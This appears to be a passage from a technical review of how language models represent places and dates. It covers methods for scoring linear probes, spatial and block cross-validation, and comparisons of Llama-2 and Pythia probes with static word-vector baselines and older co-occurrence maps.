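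A point between two days may mean that the model is unsure which one is right. They tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the two days became equally likely, the hidden states moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed close to one day's spoke or the other's. The average of the two clusters would fall in the gap between them, where there were few actual states. This is weaker evidence than the clock-time test because they read the state at the full stop, and in their own sample of web text the weekday was hardly readable after the token that names it.

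That sample contained 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in a weekday. They used a third of the excerpts to find the weekday plane and plotted the rest. States for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius, and neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart, so the gaps between days at first looked well filled. They then replaced the last word of every excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average state of the seven versions from each one. The spread fell to 0.23, leaving seven separate clusters. The preceding words had mostly shifted the whole ring without rotating it.

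Someone applying a circular probe to ordinary text could easily mistake such a shift for an intermediate day. Subtracting the average over all seven versions of the sentence avoids this.

The web-text test could only detect what happens at the names of the seven days. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues had found "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. So at least a few places between the named days and months have a meaning, but these are additional separate points and not evidence of a continuous scale.

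## Scoring coordinate and date probes

The Llama-2-70B probe has an R² of 0.91 on places around the world, but R² doesn't measure how many kilometres off a typical prediction is, or whether the probe can distinguish the north of a country from its south. Other scores help with those questions, though each misses something too. The choice of test names matters at least as much as the choice of score.

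### What each score hides

Because R² squares the errors, a few very bad predictions can dominate it. It also depends on how widely the true values are spread, so scores from different lists are hard to compare. Errors of 10 km would hardly lower R² on the world list but would lower it sharply on the New York list, because the city is only about 50 km across.

Spearman correlation uses only ranks. Sort the places by true latitude and again by predicted latitude, and let d be the difference between a place's two ranks. Without ties,

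ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of places. A probe that halved every latitude would get a perfect ρ of 1, so a high ρ doesn't mean that the predictions are anywhere near the right places.

The median error, in kilometres or years, is the easiest score to interpret. Half the predictions are closer than this, but the rest could be off by any amount. The median error can differ widely between probes with similar R². Barenholtz compared Pythia-2.8B with static entity vectors on the same 5,984 held-out places. Pythia had an R² of 0.77 for latitude and 0.81 for longitude, and the entity vectors had 0.79 for both. The median errors were 1,192 km for Pythia and 2,448 km for the entity vectors. Since the R² values were similar despite Pythia's lower median error, Pythia presumably also made more of the very large errors, which lower R² the most.

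Gurnee and Tegmark add a score they call proximity error, because missing by 500 km matters more on the American East Coast than in Siberia. The score for Boston is the share of places whose predicted locations are closer to the real Boston than Boston's own prediction is. Zero is the best score, and random guessing gives 0.5. A poor prediction for an isolated place can still score well. Easter Island is about 2,000 km from its nearest inhabited neighbour, so a probe could miss it by 1,500 km and still have a proximity error near zero, as long as few other predictions land closer to the island.

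### Degrees and kilometres

A degree of latitude is about 111 km everywhere. A degree of longitude is 111 km times the cosine of the latitude, so it shrinks to 56 km at 60° north, roughly the latitude of Oslo, and to 19 km at 80°. R² on raw longitudes counts a 10-degree error near Oslo the same as one near Quito, although the error near Oslo is half the distance.

The jump in longitude at the date line distorts scores too. If an island lies at 179° and the probe predicts −179°, the raw error is 358 degrees instead of 2. In one of Barenholtz's tests, Pythia's median longitude error for Oceania was 181 degrees, though two longitudes can be at most 180 degrees apart. The jump also distorts averages. Two Fijian islands at 178° east and 179° west have a mean longitude of −0.5°, which is close to London's.

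The distance over the Earth's surface avoids both problems. For two points with latitudes φ₁ and φ₂ and longitudes that differ by Δθ,

distance = 6,371 km × arccos(sin φ₁ sin φ₂ + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ cos Δθ)

with the arccosine in radians. Differences of 2 and 358 degrees have the same cosine, so the break at the date line disappears, and the factor cos φ₁ cos φ₂ accounts for the shrinking degrees. This fixes the scoring but not the fitting, which needs different targets, such as the points on a sphere in *There is a globe in your LLM*.

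### Guessing the country

Take six towns, three at latitudes 40, 42 and 44 in one country and three at 60, 62 and 64 in another. Someone who knows only the country can guess its mean, 42 or 62. Four of these guesses are off by 2 degrees and two are exact, so the squared errors add up to 16. The squared deviations from the overall mean of 52 add up to 616, and

R² = 1 − 16/616 = 0.97

with no ordering inside either country. Other guesses for the same towns show how far the scores can come apart:

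| Guesses | R² | Spearman | Median error | Within-country correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country means: 42, 42, 42, 62, 62, 62 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 2° | 0 |
| Order reversed in each country: 44, 42, 40, 64, 62, 60 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 4° | −1 |
| Right order, countries too far apart: 35, 37, 39, 65, 67, 69 | 0.76 | 1 | 5° | 1 |
| Every latitude halved: 20, 21, 22, 30, 31, 32 | −5.83 | 1 | 26° | 1 |

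The last column shows the correlation between the true latitudes and the guesses after subtracting each country's average from both. When every guess is its country's mean, this subtraction reduces all the guesses to zero, so the correlation is undefined and counts as 0.

Barenholtz uses this within-group correlation together with a group-mean oracle, which predicts from the true country or century alone. On the real lists, the oracle has an R² of 0.96 for latitude, 0.97 for longitude and 1.00 for year of death. The last figure is less surprising given that death years spread evenly over one century have a standard deviation of 29 years, compared with more than 400 for the whole list. Getting the order right within every century could therefore add at most about half a percentage point to R².

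One weakness of within-group correlation is that it depends on the choice of group. The country oracle has a correlation of 0.92 for latitude within continents, so a probe can order places well within a continent without distinguishing between places in the same country. Another weakness is that large countries influence the score most, because a place in Russia can be much further from the national average than a place in Belgium.

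A probe that often gets the country wrong also adds noise to the order of places within each country. After Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2-7B's hidden states that the country label could predict and refitted the probe, the within-country correlation for latitude rose from 0.35 to 0.55. A low within-country correlation may therefore mean that the probe mostly distinguishes between countries, even though the hidden states contain some information about the order of places within them.

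### Neighbours in the training set

Nearby places tend to resemble one another, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. Places in the same district share a language and naming customs, and are discussed alongside the same topics. The equivalent for dates is temporal autocorrelation. People who died in the same decade are associated with the same wars, rulers and titles.

A random split puts members of every neighbourhood in both the training and test sets. If the roughly 31,700 training places on the world list were spread randomly over the Earth's land, the average test place would be about 35 km from the nearest of them. A probe can then score well by recognising the neighbourhood, without any information about how neighbourhoods lie relative to one another.

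Ecologists have measured how much this can inflate a model's score. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) predicted forest biomass in central Africa from 36 satellite and environmental variables, using inventories of 11.8 million trees. With random splits, R² was 0.53. When they left out whole clusters of sites, each up to 150 km across, R² fell to 0.14, and the typical error was only slightly smaller than if they had guessed the mean. They also tested one site at a time, removing all training sites within a given radius. R² was about 0.15 at 50 km and almost zero beyond 100 km.

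As one check, Ploton and colleagues used the same 36 variables to predict each site's location, with a typical error of about 25 km. The variables describe climate, terrain and reflected light, but their combinations are distinctive enough to identify a location. This matters for coordinate probes because anything that varies from place to place can be used in the same way, including the words that tend to appear near a name.

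Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, found similarly optimistic scores when the groups were individual animals. They modelled which habitats 43 elk chose. The model looked outstanding when every elk contributed positions to both the training and test data, but noticeably worse when tested on elk left out of training. In simulated landscapes, where they knew the true error, splitting the data into blocks gave much better estimates of it than splitting at random. The blocks had to be considerably larger than the distance over which the model's errors were correlated.

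Blocks can also make a model look worse than it is. Leaving out a whole region may remove every example of a climate, so the model has to extrapolate even though it is meant to fill gaps. Roberts and colleagues recommend keeping blocks no larger than necessary and assigning them to folds in a checkerboard pattern, so that each fold covers the full range of conditions. Repeating the test with several block sizes shows how far from the training data the predictions remain useful.

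### When blocks are too harsh

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) reject spatial splits altogether. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, which let them calculate a model's real error over the whole area. They drew 500 samples of 500 points with each of three sampling methods. Random splits estimated the error almost correctly when the points were spread over the area, but underestimated it when the points were clustered. Spatial splits overestimated the error in every case. They recommend testing a map on a fresh random sample of the area it covers.

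The two sides were testing different things. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, reproduced the Amazon simulation with more sampling patterns and concluded that a split should match the model's intended use. If the model will predict points 200 km from its training data, the test points should be about that far away too. Splits designed this way gave reliable error estimates except when the model had to predict an entirely new region, where even spatial splits made the error look too small.

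Probe studies try to explain how a language model arranges places. Their purpose differs from that of biomass maps, because the coordinates they predict are already known. Linnenbrink and colleagues suggest that explanatory work probably needs splits that force extrapolation, but a random split is still the right way to test whether the hidden states contain location information.

The choice of split can change which method performs best. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, the researchers trained language models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London. Giving the models coordinates as text worked best for locations in the training data, but a continuous location code worked better in regions left out of training. The researchers scored their layer probes only on a random split, so the location-tuned models' lower probe errors aren't evidence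 that they generalise to left-out regions.

### Leaving out countries, centuries and types of name

Gurnee and Tegmark refitted their probes, leaving out one block at a time (a country, state, borough, century, decade or year). They compared the proximity error for the missing block with its error under the ordinary split. They also left out whole types of item, such as films. This table gives the averages for Llama-2-70B.

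| List | Block | Block in training | Block left out | Type in training | Type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Artworks | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
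| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

When a country was missing from the probe's training data, the error more than doubled but stayed well below the 0.5 of random guessing. Separate features for each country can't explain this better-than-random result, because a probe relying on them would put the missing country's places near the average of the training data.

In plots of the predictions, countries left out of the probe's training data lay in roughly the right direction from the centre of that data but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own spatial coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them to degrees. Features for larger regions could also produce this pattern.

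The New York result is close to chance. The city has only five boroughs, so leaving one out removes a large part of the map. For historical figures, leaving out a century made almost no difference. That is consistent with a timeline, but also with features that each span several centuries.

The tests by type leave out one type of entity, such as lakes, when fitting the probe. The probe would fail on lakes if the model stored their latitudes along a direction unrelated to the one for cities. Most errors rose only moderately. Artworks were the main exception, but their rank correlation stayed high, so Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the probe ordered the missing type correctly but shifted all its dates, because songs, books and films are spread differently over the decades. They never left out the type that made up most of a list, such as songs, so these probes always had plenty of training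 data.

### Leaving out continents and periods

Barenholtz removed much larger blocks, either one of five continents or one of five periods with equal numbers of historical figures. Every representation then had a negative R² on coordinates. Llama-2-7B scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with 0.89 for both on random splits. For year of death, the static vectors also scored below zero, but Pythia fell from 0.68 to 0.11 and Llama-2 from 0.78 to 0.19.

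These scores pool the predictions for all five blocks, because R² within a single block is hard to interpret when the true values there vary so little. Suppose a probe puts the three southern towns from the earlier example in the right order but each 5 degrees too far north. The squared errors add up to 75 and the squared deviations from the country's mean add up to 8, so R² is 1 − 75/8, or about −8.4.

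Even for pooled scores, zero is too strict a standard. It is the score for guessing the mean of all the places, and a probe fitted without the Americas can't know that mean. If it has learned nothing, the best it can do is guess the mean of the other continents, which lies further from the Americas. With k blocks of equal size, this guess scores

R² = −η² × [(k/(k − 1))² − 1]

where η² is the share of the variance that lies between blocks. For 200 countries the result is about −0.01, but for five blocks it can be as low as −0.56. The continents on the list are unequal in size, and rough central longitudes for each of them give about −0.7. Llama-2's −0.64 for longitude is therefore close to the score of a probe that has learned nothing. By the same reasoning, the positive scores for periods are better than they look.

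Another reason longitude is a harsh test is that a linear probe can fail on it even if the model represents places perfectly as points on a globe. A probe fitted to places spread evenly along the equator from 0 to 180° east would read longitude θ from the coordinate x = cos θ, which falls steadily over that range. But x is 0 at both 90° east and 90° west, so the probe would put a place at 90° west on the wrong side of the world. Failing to predict longitude on a continent left out of the fitting therefore doesn't rule out a globe. This problem doesn't explain the negative score for latitude, which rises steadily with the globe's vertical axis on every continent.

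Choosing the penalty by leave-one-out validation may have worsened the results on a new continent, because this method favors a penalty that works well on regions in the training data. A heavier penalty might have done better.

The two sets of results are compatible. A missing country usually has neighbours in the training data, so the probe can interpolate, while for a missing continent it must extrapolate to names unlike any it was fitted on. The periods fall in between, since three of the five have training data on both sides. The two sets of results also use different scores. A country that the probe puts in the right direction but at half the right distance can still have a low proximity error, while R² penalises the full miss. Model size does not explain the difference, because Llama-2-7B's error on missing countries was 0.170, almost the same as the 70B model's.

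Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model represents each place as a blend of nearby reference points, in a mesh with several levels of detail. This would explain both outcomes. A probe fitted without France can learn the positions of the surrounding reference points from Spain and Belgium, but a probe fitted without the Americas has no data on where the American ones belong. Overlapping regional features would produce much the same results, so these holdouts can't distinguish between the two explanations.

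### A scoring checklist

1. Decide which claim to test. Use a random split for presence and block holdouts for arrangement.
2. Keep related items on the same side of the split. Choose the layer and penalty inside the training data, using the same kind of split as in the final test.
3. Measure errors for places as distances over the Earth's surface. Report the median next to R², and add the 90th percentile to show how bad the worst misses are.
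4. Report the group-mean oracle's R² and the within-group correlation, with groups as small as the data allow.
5. Leave out blocks of several sizes, pool the predictions, and compare the result with guessing the mean of the remaining data.
6. Resample whole countries or centuries to get confidence intervals, as Barenholtz did, because a thousand places in one country are not a thousand independent tests.

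## Comparing with static word vectors

Llama-2-7B's R² of 0.88 for latitude is hard to judge without a score for a much simpler representation of the same names. Static word vectors are the obvious candidate, since with them no network processes the name.

### Small models against Word2Vec

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, had already tried this on smaller models. On 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants, they compared Word2Vec with GPT-2 and with two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in missing words. They put each city's name into short sentences such as "She moved to X" and averaged its hidden states over the last four layers. They trained the probes on 80% of the cities.

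Their score compares a probe's average miss, in kilometres, with that of a probe trained on shuffled coordinates:

error reduction = 1 − (average miss, real coordinates) / (average miss, shuffled coordinates)

If the real probe's error is 2,500 km and the shuffled probe's is 7,500 km, the score is 0.67. The probes also predicted each city's population, with squared error used instead of distance.

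| Target | Probe | Word2Vec | BERT | BERT-large | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Neural network | 0.666 | 0.479 | 0.585 | 0.424 | 0.466 | 0.517 |
| Coordinates | Linear | 0.498 | 0.454 | 0.555 | 0.364 | 0.398 | 0.466 |
| Population | Neural network | 0.507 | 0.694 | 0.704 | 0.624 | 0.696 | 0.707 |
| Population | Linear | 0.628 | 0.539 | 0.550 | 0.447 | 0.403 | 0.531 |

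Word2Vec predicted coordinates better than every language model when the probe was a small neural network, and only BERT-large beat it when the probe was linear. On population, Word2Vec came last with the neural network and first with the linear probe. The coordinate probes missed by 2,500 to 5,000 km on average. Liétard and colleagues concluded that all these models contain limited geographic information and that, overall, the newer ones do no better than Word2Vec. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa beat the smaller ones on coordinates, which they took as a sign that more geographic information can be learned from text.

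The comparison wasn't quite even, because Word2Vec was trained on 150 billion words of news and BERT on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. The linear probes also used the same untuned penalty for every representation. A fixed penalty restricts a probe more when the vectors have small entries, because the probe then needs larger weights. This may be why Word2Vec lost its lead on coordinates.

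Gurnee and Tegmark respond briefly that the older studies of word vectors covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Liétard and colleagues used thousands of cities, so for that study Gurnee and Tegmark point to model size instead. Its largest model had 345 million parameters, which they describe as 500 times smaller than Llama-2-70B. (The ratio is closer to 200.) Godey and colleagues did find that scores rose with model size in several model families. But a large model's high score doesn't show how word vectors would do on the same 39,585 places, and Gurnee and Tegmark didn't test that.

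### What a baseline has to hold fixed

Ideally, the two probes should differ only in the representation. Using the same names for both is difficult because some names have no static vector. Wikipedia2Vec, a set of word and entity vectors trained on Wikipedia, has entity vectors for 89% of the places on the world list but only 63% of the historical figures. The names it lacks are harder for every representation. Barenholtz found that Llama-2-7B had an R² of 0.82 for year of death on figures with an entity vector and 0.68 on the rest.

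Over both groups together, Llama-2 scores 0.78. Entity vectors score 0.80 on the figures they cover, so anyone who put those two numbers side by side would conclude that the entity vectors had won, although Llama-2 is slightly ahead on the shared names. (Part of the drop from 0.82 to 0.68 is arithmetic. Death years vary less among the figures without an entity vector, and errors of the same size would already give an R² of about 0.73.)

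Both probes also need the same training and test names and the same method of choosing the penalty. The penalty itself should differ because the vectors are on different scales. The probes also need the same type of decoder, because in the 2021 study, switching decoders alone changed which vectors performed best.

The models also differ in their number of features, usually 300 for GloVe and 4,096 for Llama-2-7B. In Barenholtz's test with 300 principal components, R² fell by no more than 0.02 for both coordinates and year of death, though the within-country correlation for latitude fell from 0.35 to 0.29. The number of features therefore explains very little of a gap of 0.3 or 0.4 in R².

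Training text is much harder to match, and no single baseline controls for everything. These are the useful ones:

| Baseline | What the probe can draw on | What a better score for the model suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors, averaged over the name | Fixed associations of each word | The model has more than its words' separate associations |
| Entity vector | Fixed associations of one identified place or person | The model has more than this, even when the baseline knows who or what the name refers to |
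| Input embedding of the last token | The model's own starting vector for the end of the name | Earlier tokens or later processing add information |
| Input embeddings averaged over the name | All the starting vectors, with the same training text and width | The layers add information |
| Untrained model | Spelling that names share, mixed by random weights | Training adds information |

In *Position*, an argument against inflated claims about AI, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) recovered a rough world map from a small network with random weights, using places in ten countries that lead football's world rankings. It is easy to read too much into this result, because the network received each place's true coordinates, halved and with some noise added, among many random numbers, rather than place names. Doubling the latitude input gives the true latitude to within a few degrees.

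The experiment shows that a random network can preserve information that is already in its inputs. Altmeyer and colleagues use it to argue that nobody should be surprised by maps in Llama-2, whose training data very probably contained coordinates or things closely correlated with them. The experiment doesn't show how well a probe would do on an untrained Llama-2 given only the words "Los Angeles". That baseline would measure how well a probe can predict location from shared spelling. For example, many names ending in "-ville" are in France or the United States, and a probe could learn this even if the model's vector for "ville" were random.

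### The released places and figures

Commenters on *There is a globe in your LLM* expected something similar from very simple models and pointed out that people had been extracting such knowledge from word embeddings since the start. Barenholtz tested word vectors on the lists that Gurnee and Tegmark released, using their split and a ridge probe for every representation.

This study has two versions, whose figures shouldn't be combined. The first, from March 2026, reported an R² of 0.71 to 0.87 for static vectors on a different set of city data. The revision of October 2026 drops an analysis of 272 cities and reports lower scores for static vectors on the released places. All other figures here are from the revision. The difference between the versions partly supports the complaint about small samples, but it suggests that testing on a few hundred cities can make word vectors look better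 than they are, not worse.

This table covers the 6,690 held-out places and 7,316 held-out figures for which GloVe has at least one word. Pairs of numbers are for latitude and longitude.

| Representation | R², places | Within-country correlation | R², year of death | Within-century correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
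| Llama-2-7B, last input embedding | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, averaged input embeddings | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

Averaged word vectors, which carry no word order or context, explain about half the variance in where places are and when people died. Llama-2 explains much more. The share of variance it explains is higher than GloVe's by 0.41 for latitude, 0.35 for longitude and 0.28 for year of death, and the 95% intervals for these differences, from resampling whole countries or centuries, exclude zero. The median error on year of death is 175 years for GloVe and 95 for Llama-2.

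The averaged input embeddings are the most closely matched baseline in the table because they come from the same model as the hidden states, with the same training text and number of features. They score about as well as Word2Vec on places, so the jump from 0.53 to 0.88 on latitude must come from how the layers process the tokens rather than from just collecting the pieces of a name. But training shapes these embeddings to be useful to the layers above, and a rare name that the tokenizer splits into fragments has no vector of its own. The average may therefore understate how well fixed vectors trained on the same text could do.

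### Telling the baseline which place is meant

Unlike averaged word vectors, entity vectors can distinguish one Washington County from another. Barenholtz scored entity vectors on the 5,984 held-out places and 4,707 held-out figures that have them. The second row uses word vectors from the same Wikipedia2Vec set.

| Representation | R², places | Median miss | R², year of death | Median miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
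| GloVe, words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The latitude scores give a rough idea of where the gap between GloVe and Llama-2 comes from. Switching from GloVe to Wikipedia2Vec's word vectors adds 0.13, switching from words to the entity adds 0.18, and Llama-2 adds the last 0.10. For year of death, the same steps add 0.11, 0.15 and 0.02. The switch from words to entities makes the largest difference for longitude too, and it is also the cleanest comparison, since both sets of vectors come from the same training on Wikipedia. A good part of Llama-2's lead over GloVe may therefore come from working out which place or person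 a name refers to. (These are differences between separate systems, so they don't prove that Llama-2 gets its accuracy this way.)

On year of death, the remaining difference between Llama-2 and the entity vectors is indistinguishable from zero (95% interval −0.04 to 0.05). On places, Llama-2's lead of about 0.11 is reliable (interval 0.07 to 0.24).

### Removing what word vectors predict

Two representations can get similar scores from different information, so Barenholtz also tested how much they overlap. The test fits a linear map B from the static vectors S to the hidden states A, and uses it to split the hidden states into a predicted part and a remainder:

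A = SB + (A − SB)

A new probe then reads only the remainder. The predicted part made up at most a third of the variance in the hidden states, but removing it lowered Llama-2's R² from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 on coordinates, and from 0.78 to about 0.3 on year of death. The scores were almost unchanged in two controls, one that removed the same amount of variance along random directions and one that used word vectors from the wrong names.

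This looks like strong evidence that Llama-2's map is mostly made of word associations, but the drop follows almost entirely from scores in the earlier table. For ordinary least squares,

R²(A and S together) = R²(S) + R²(remainder)

Barenholtz found that adding the static vectors to the hidden states raised R² by at most 0.01, so the left side of the equation is about 0.88. The remainder therefore has to score about 0.41 for latitude, where GloVe scores 0.47, and about 0.31 for longitude, where Word2Vec scores 0.57. The equation is exact only on training data and without a ridge penalty, but its results are close to the reported range. The R² of a model that stored every latitude perfectly would also drop, from 1 to 0.53, if we removed what GloVe predicts. The small gain from adding the static vectors is the useful finding, because it means word vectors contain almost nothing about location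 or date that a linear probe can't already get from Llama-2.

The same goes for removing everything that the country label predicts, which left an R² of 0.01 or less. Country averages alone reach an R² of 0.96 on latitude, so even exact coordinates would have scored only about 0.04 after this removal.

The order of places within countries is more informative. After removing the country label, Barenholtz found that a new probe on Llama-2 had within-country correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed whatever else the static vectors predicted, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 after a random removal of the same size. So the static vectors capture some of the order within countries, but most of it remains without them. This is probably the study's best evidence that Llama-2 has geographic information that averaged word vectors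 lack, though removing what entity vectors predict might have lowered the correlations further. For historical figures within centuries, the equivalent correlation fell from 0.13 to 0.03.

### How much of an advantage the model has

Llama-2's advantage on places looks larger in kilometres than in R². Half its predictions fall within 758 km of the true location, compared with 2,448 km for the entity vectors, a threefold difference. The R² values are 0.89 for Llama-2 and 0.79 for the entity vectors.

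Still, going 758 km in any direction from the middle of mainland France would take you outside it. Most of the advantage comes from getting the country right, or nearly right. Within countries, the correlation for latitude on these places is 0.36 for Llama-2 and 0.25 for the entity vectors. Only about 4% of the variance in latitude is within countries, and a correlation of 0.36 explains at most 13% of that, or half a percentage point of R².

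Barenholtz confirmed this by replacing each prediction of the Llama-2 probe with the probe's average prediction for the place's true country. This removes every distinction the probe makes within a country, yet R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93. The same replacement by century raised R² for year of death from 0.78 to 0.94. The probe's biggest errors are evidently in identifying the right country or century, which is also where the language model outperforms word vectors the most.

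However, the entity vectors have two advantages over Llama-2. Someone has to know in advance that "Fully" is the Swiss town to look up the right vector, while Llama-2 gets only the string. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which supplied most of the names on these lists. An article about a small town usually starts by naming its country and region, so much of the coarse sorting comes directly from training on that article. Barenholtz accepts both points and presents the entity vectors as an existence proof, not as a fair competitor. They show that fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's score once the entity is identified.

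The word-vector scores probably underestimate what word associations can support. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name, for example, gives "County" as much weight as "Dallas". Combining the same vectors in a better way might well narrow the gap.

Barenholtz tested no language model larger than Llama-2-7B, but Gurnee and Tegmark make their strongest claims about Llama-2-70B. The larger model's published R² is only 0.03 higher than the 7B model's on world places and 0.05 higher on historical figures. However, R² has little room to rise near its maximum, so the larger model's location errors could still be much smaller in kilometres. The New York list would be a harder test for both language models and word vectors. All its places are in one city, so knowing the country wouldn't help, and any advantage over word vectors would have to come from more detailed geographic information.

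## Which words give away a place or a period

Any information about a place or a date in averaged word vectors must come from the words that tend to appear near the name. Psychologists drew maps from such patterns years before large language models existed.

### Maps from newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested whether newspapers mention neighbouring cities together. They took 50 of the largest US cities and samples of three to five million words from each of three newspapers, published between 1994 and 1996. They used latent semantic analysis (LSA), which counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses the resulting table so that every word has a vector of 300 numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, even if they never share a paragraph.

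Louwerse and Zwaan computed the similarity of every pair of cities. They then used multidimensional scaling, which arranges items on a flat page so that similar ones lie close together, and compared the arrangement with the real map. This table gives the correlations. For "whole map", they shifted, turned and resized one map to fit the other as well as possible. The last column compares each city's population with how often the newspaper mentions it.

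| Newspaper | Longitude | Latitude | Whole map | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| *New York Times* | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| *Los Angeles Times* | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

These maps are rough. A correlation of 0.53 corresponds to 28% of the variance, and 28 students in Memphis who marked the same cities on a blank sheet reached 0.81 for longitude and 0.83 for latitude. But the method uses no coordinates, whereas a probe is fitted to thousands of them. Without coordinates, as *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out, the layout can't distinguish the real map from one with north and south swapped. A probe's training labels provide that orientation.

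Newspaper stories often open with the name of a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville might look similar only because "Tennessee" follows both. To check this, Louwerse and Zwaan counted how often two cities appeared within four or five words of each other in a trillion words of web text. The correlation across the whole map was 0.32, so newspaper format isn't the only source of the map. Direct counts needed about 250,000 times as much text as LSA, because most pairs of cities rarely appear side by side.

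The same method worked in other languages. Louwerse, Hutchinson and Cai (2012), in *The Chinese Route Argument*, obtained whole-map correlations of 0.57 for 48 Chinese cities from Chinese books and 0.53 for 50 Middle Eastern cities from Arabic books and news. When they paired the cities at random, the correlation averaged 0.13. This chance level is above zero because turning and resizing produces some match even between unrelated maps. The *New York Times* result is therefore weaker than it looks.

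Much of the correlation comes from sorting cities by country, as it does for the probes. In the published positions for the Middle East, one of the two dimensions puts all 19 Iranian cities on one side of zero and the other 31 cities on the opposite side. The second separates the Iraqi cities from the Saudi and Syrian ones. Latakia, on the Syrian coast, and Taif, in western Saudi Arabia, come out at almost the same point although they are about 1,650 km apart.

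Tolkien's fiction makes a cleaner test because its places are invented and have no news coverage. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (Louwerse and Benesh, 2012) found that co-occurrences of city names in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predicted the cities' positions on Tolkien's map. People who had read the texts placed the cities about as well as people who had memorised the map. The co-occurrence estimates were closer to the readers' answers than to those of the people who had studied the map.

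### Fitting word vectors to coordinates

Later studies did use known coordinates, which makes them direct predecessors of the Llama-2 probes. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) used logistic regression to predict hundreds of facts in Freebase, a public database, from Word2Vec vectors for 260 countries and 1,645 cities. They trained on 60% of the entries and tested on 20%.

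Across all pairs of test items, the distance between predicted coordinates correlated with the true distance at 0.88 for cities and 0.49 for countries. Without any fitting, the similarity of two vectors correlated with distance at only −0.45 and −0.36, respectively (negative because similar vectors should mean short distances). Cities probably scored higher than countries partly because there were about 990 training cities but only 156 training countries. The other likely reason is that the training data usually included other cities from the same country as a test city, but nothing from a test country, so the country score is closer to a block holdout.

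The other facts in the database show that a good score can mean little. For each fact, Gupta and colleagues measured the gap between a country's predicted and true ranks as a share of the list's length.

| Fact | Word2Vec | Guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| GDP per person | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Telephone calling code | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Population | 0.25 | 0.42 |
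| ISO country number | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Date founded | 0.46 | 0.41 |

A probe can read calling codes because they follow geography. Codes beginning with 2 are mostly African, and those beginning with 3 or 4 are European. ISO numbers run roughly in alphabetical order, which has no effect on what people write about a country, and the regression did worse on them than guessing. So a probe can predict a quantity that the text hardly ever mentions if it correlates with something people do write about.

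Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, used the task to compare 16 sets of word vectors. They took 440 cities with one-word names, fitted a ridge regression to the 124 most frequently mentioned (chosen to cover the globe evenly), and tested it on the other 316. The regression predicted points on a sphere, like the later probe in *There is a globe in your LLM*, but they reported errors in kilometres instead of correlations. LSA vectors trained on Wikipedia did best, missing by an average of 1,437 km, compared with 2,604 km for a standard set of GloVe vectors and about 10,000 km for random placement. On average, about four of a city's ten nearest neighbours on the LSA map were also among its ten nearest in reality.

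### What neighbours have in common

The names of two Norwegian ports will appear near words for fish, ferries, snow and Norwegian politicians, even if no sentence mentions them together. Likewise, the names of two people who lived through the same war will appear near many of the same words. None of these words gives a coordinate or a date, but together they narrow down the place or period. The next section covers the mathematics of how these overlaps turn into distances, and distances into lines and circles.

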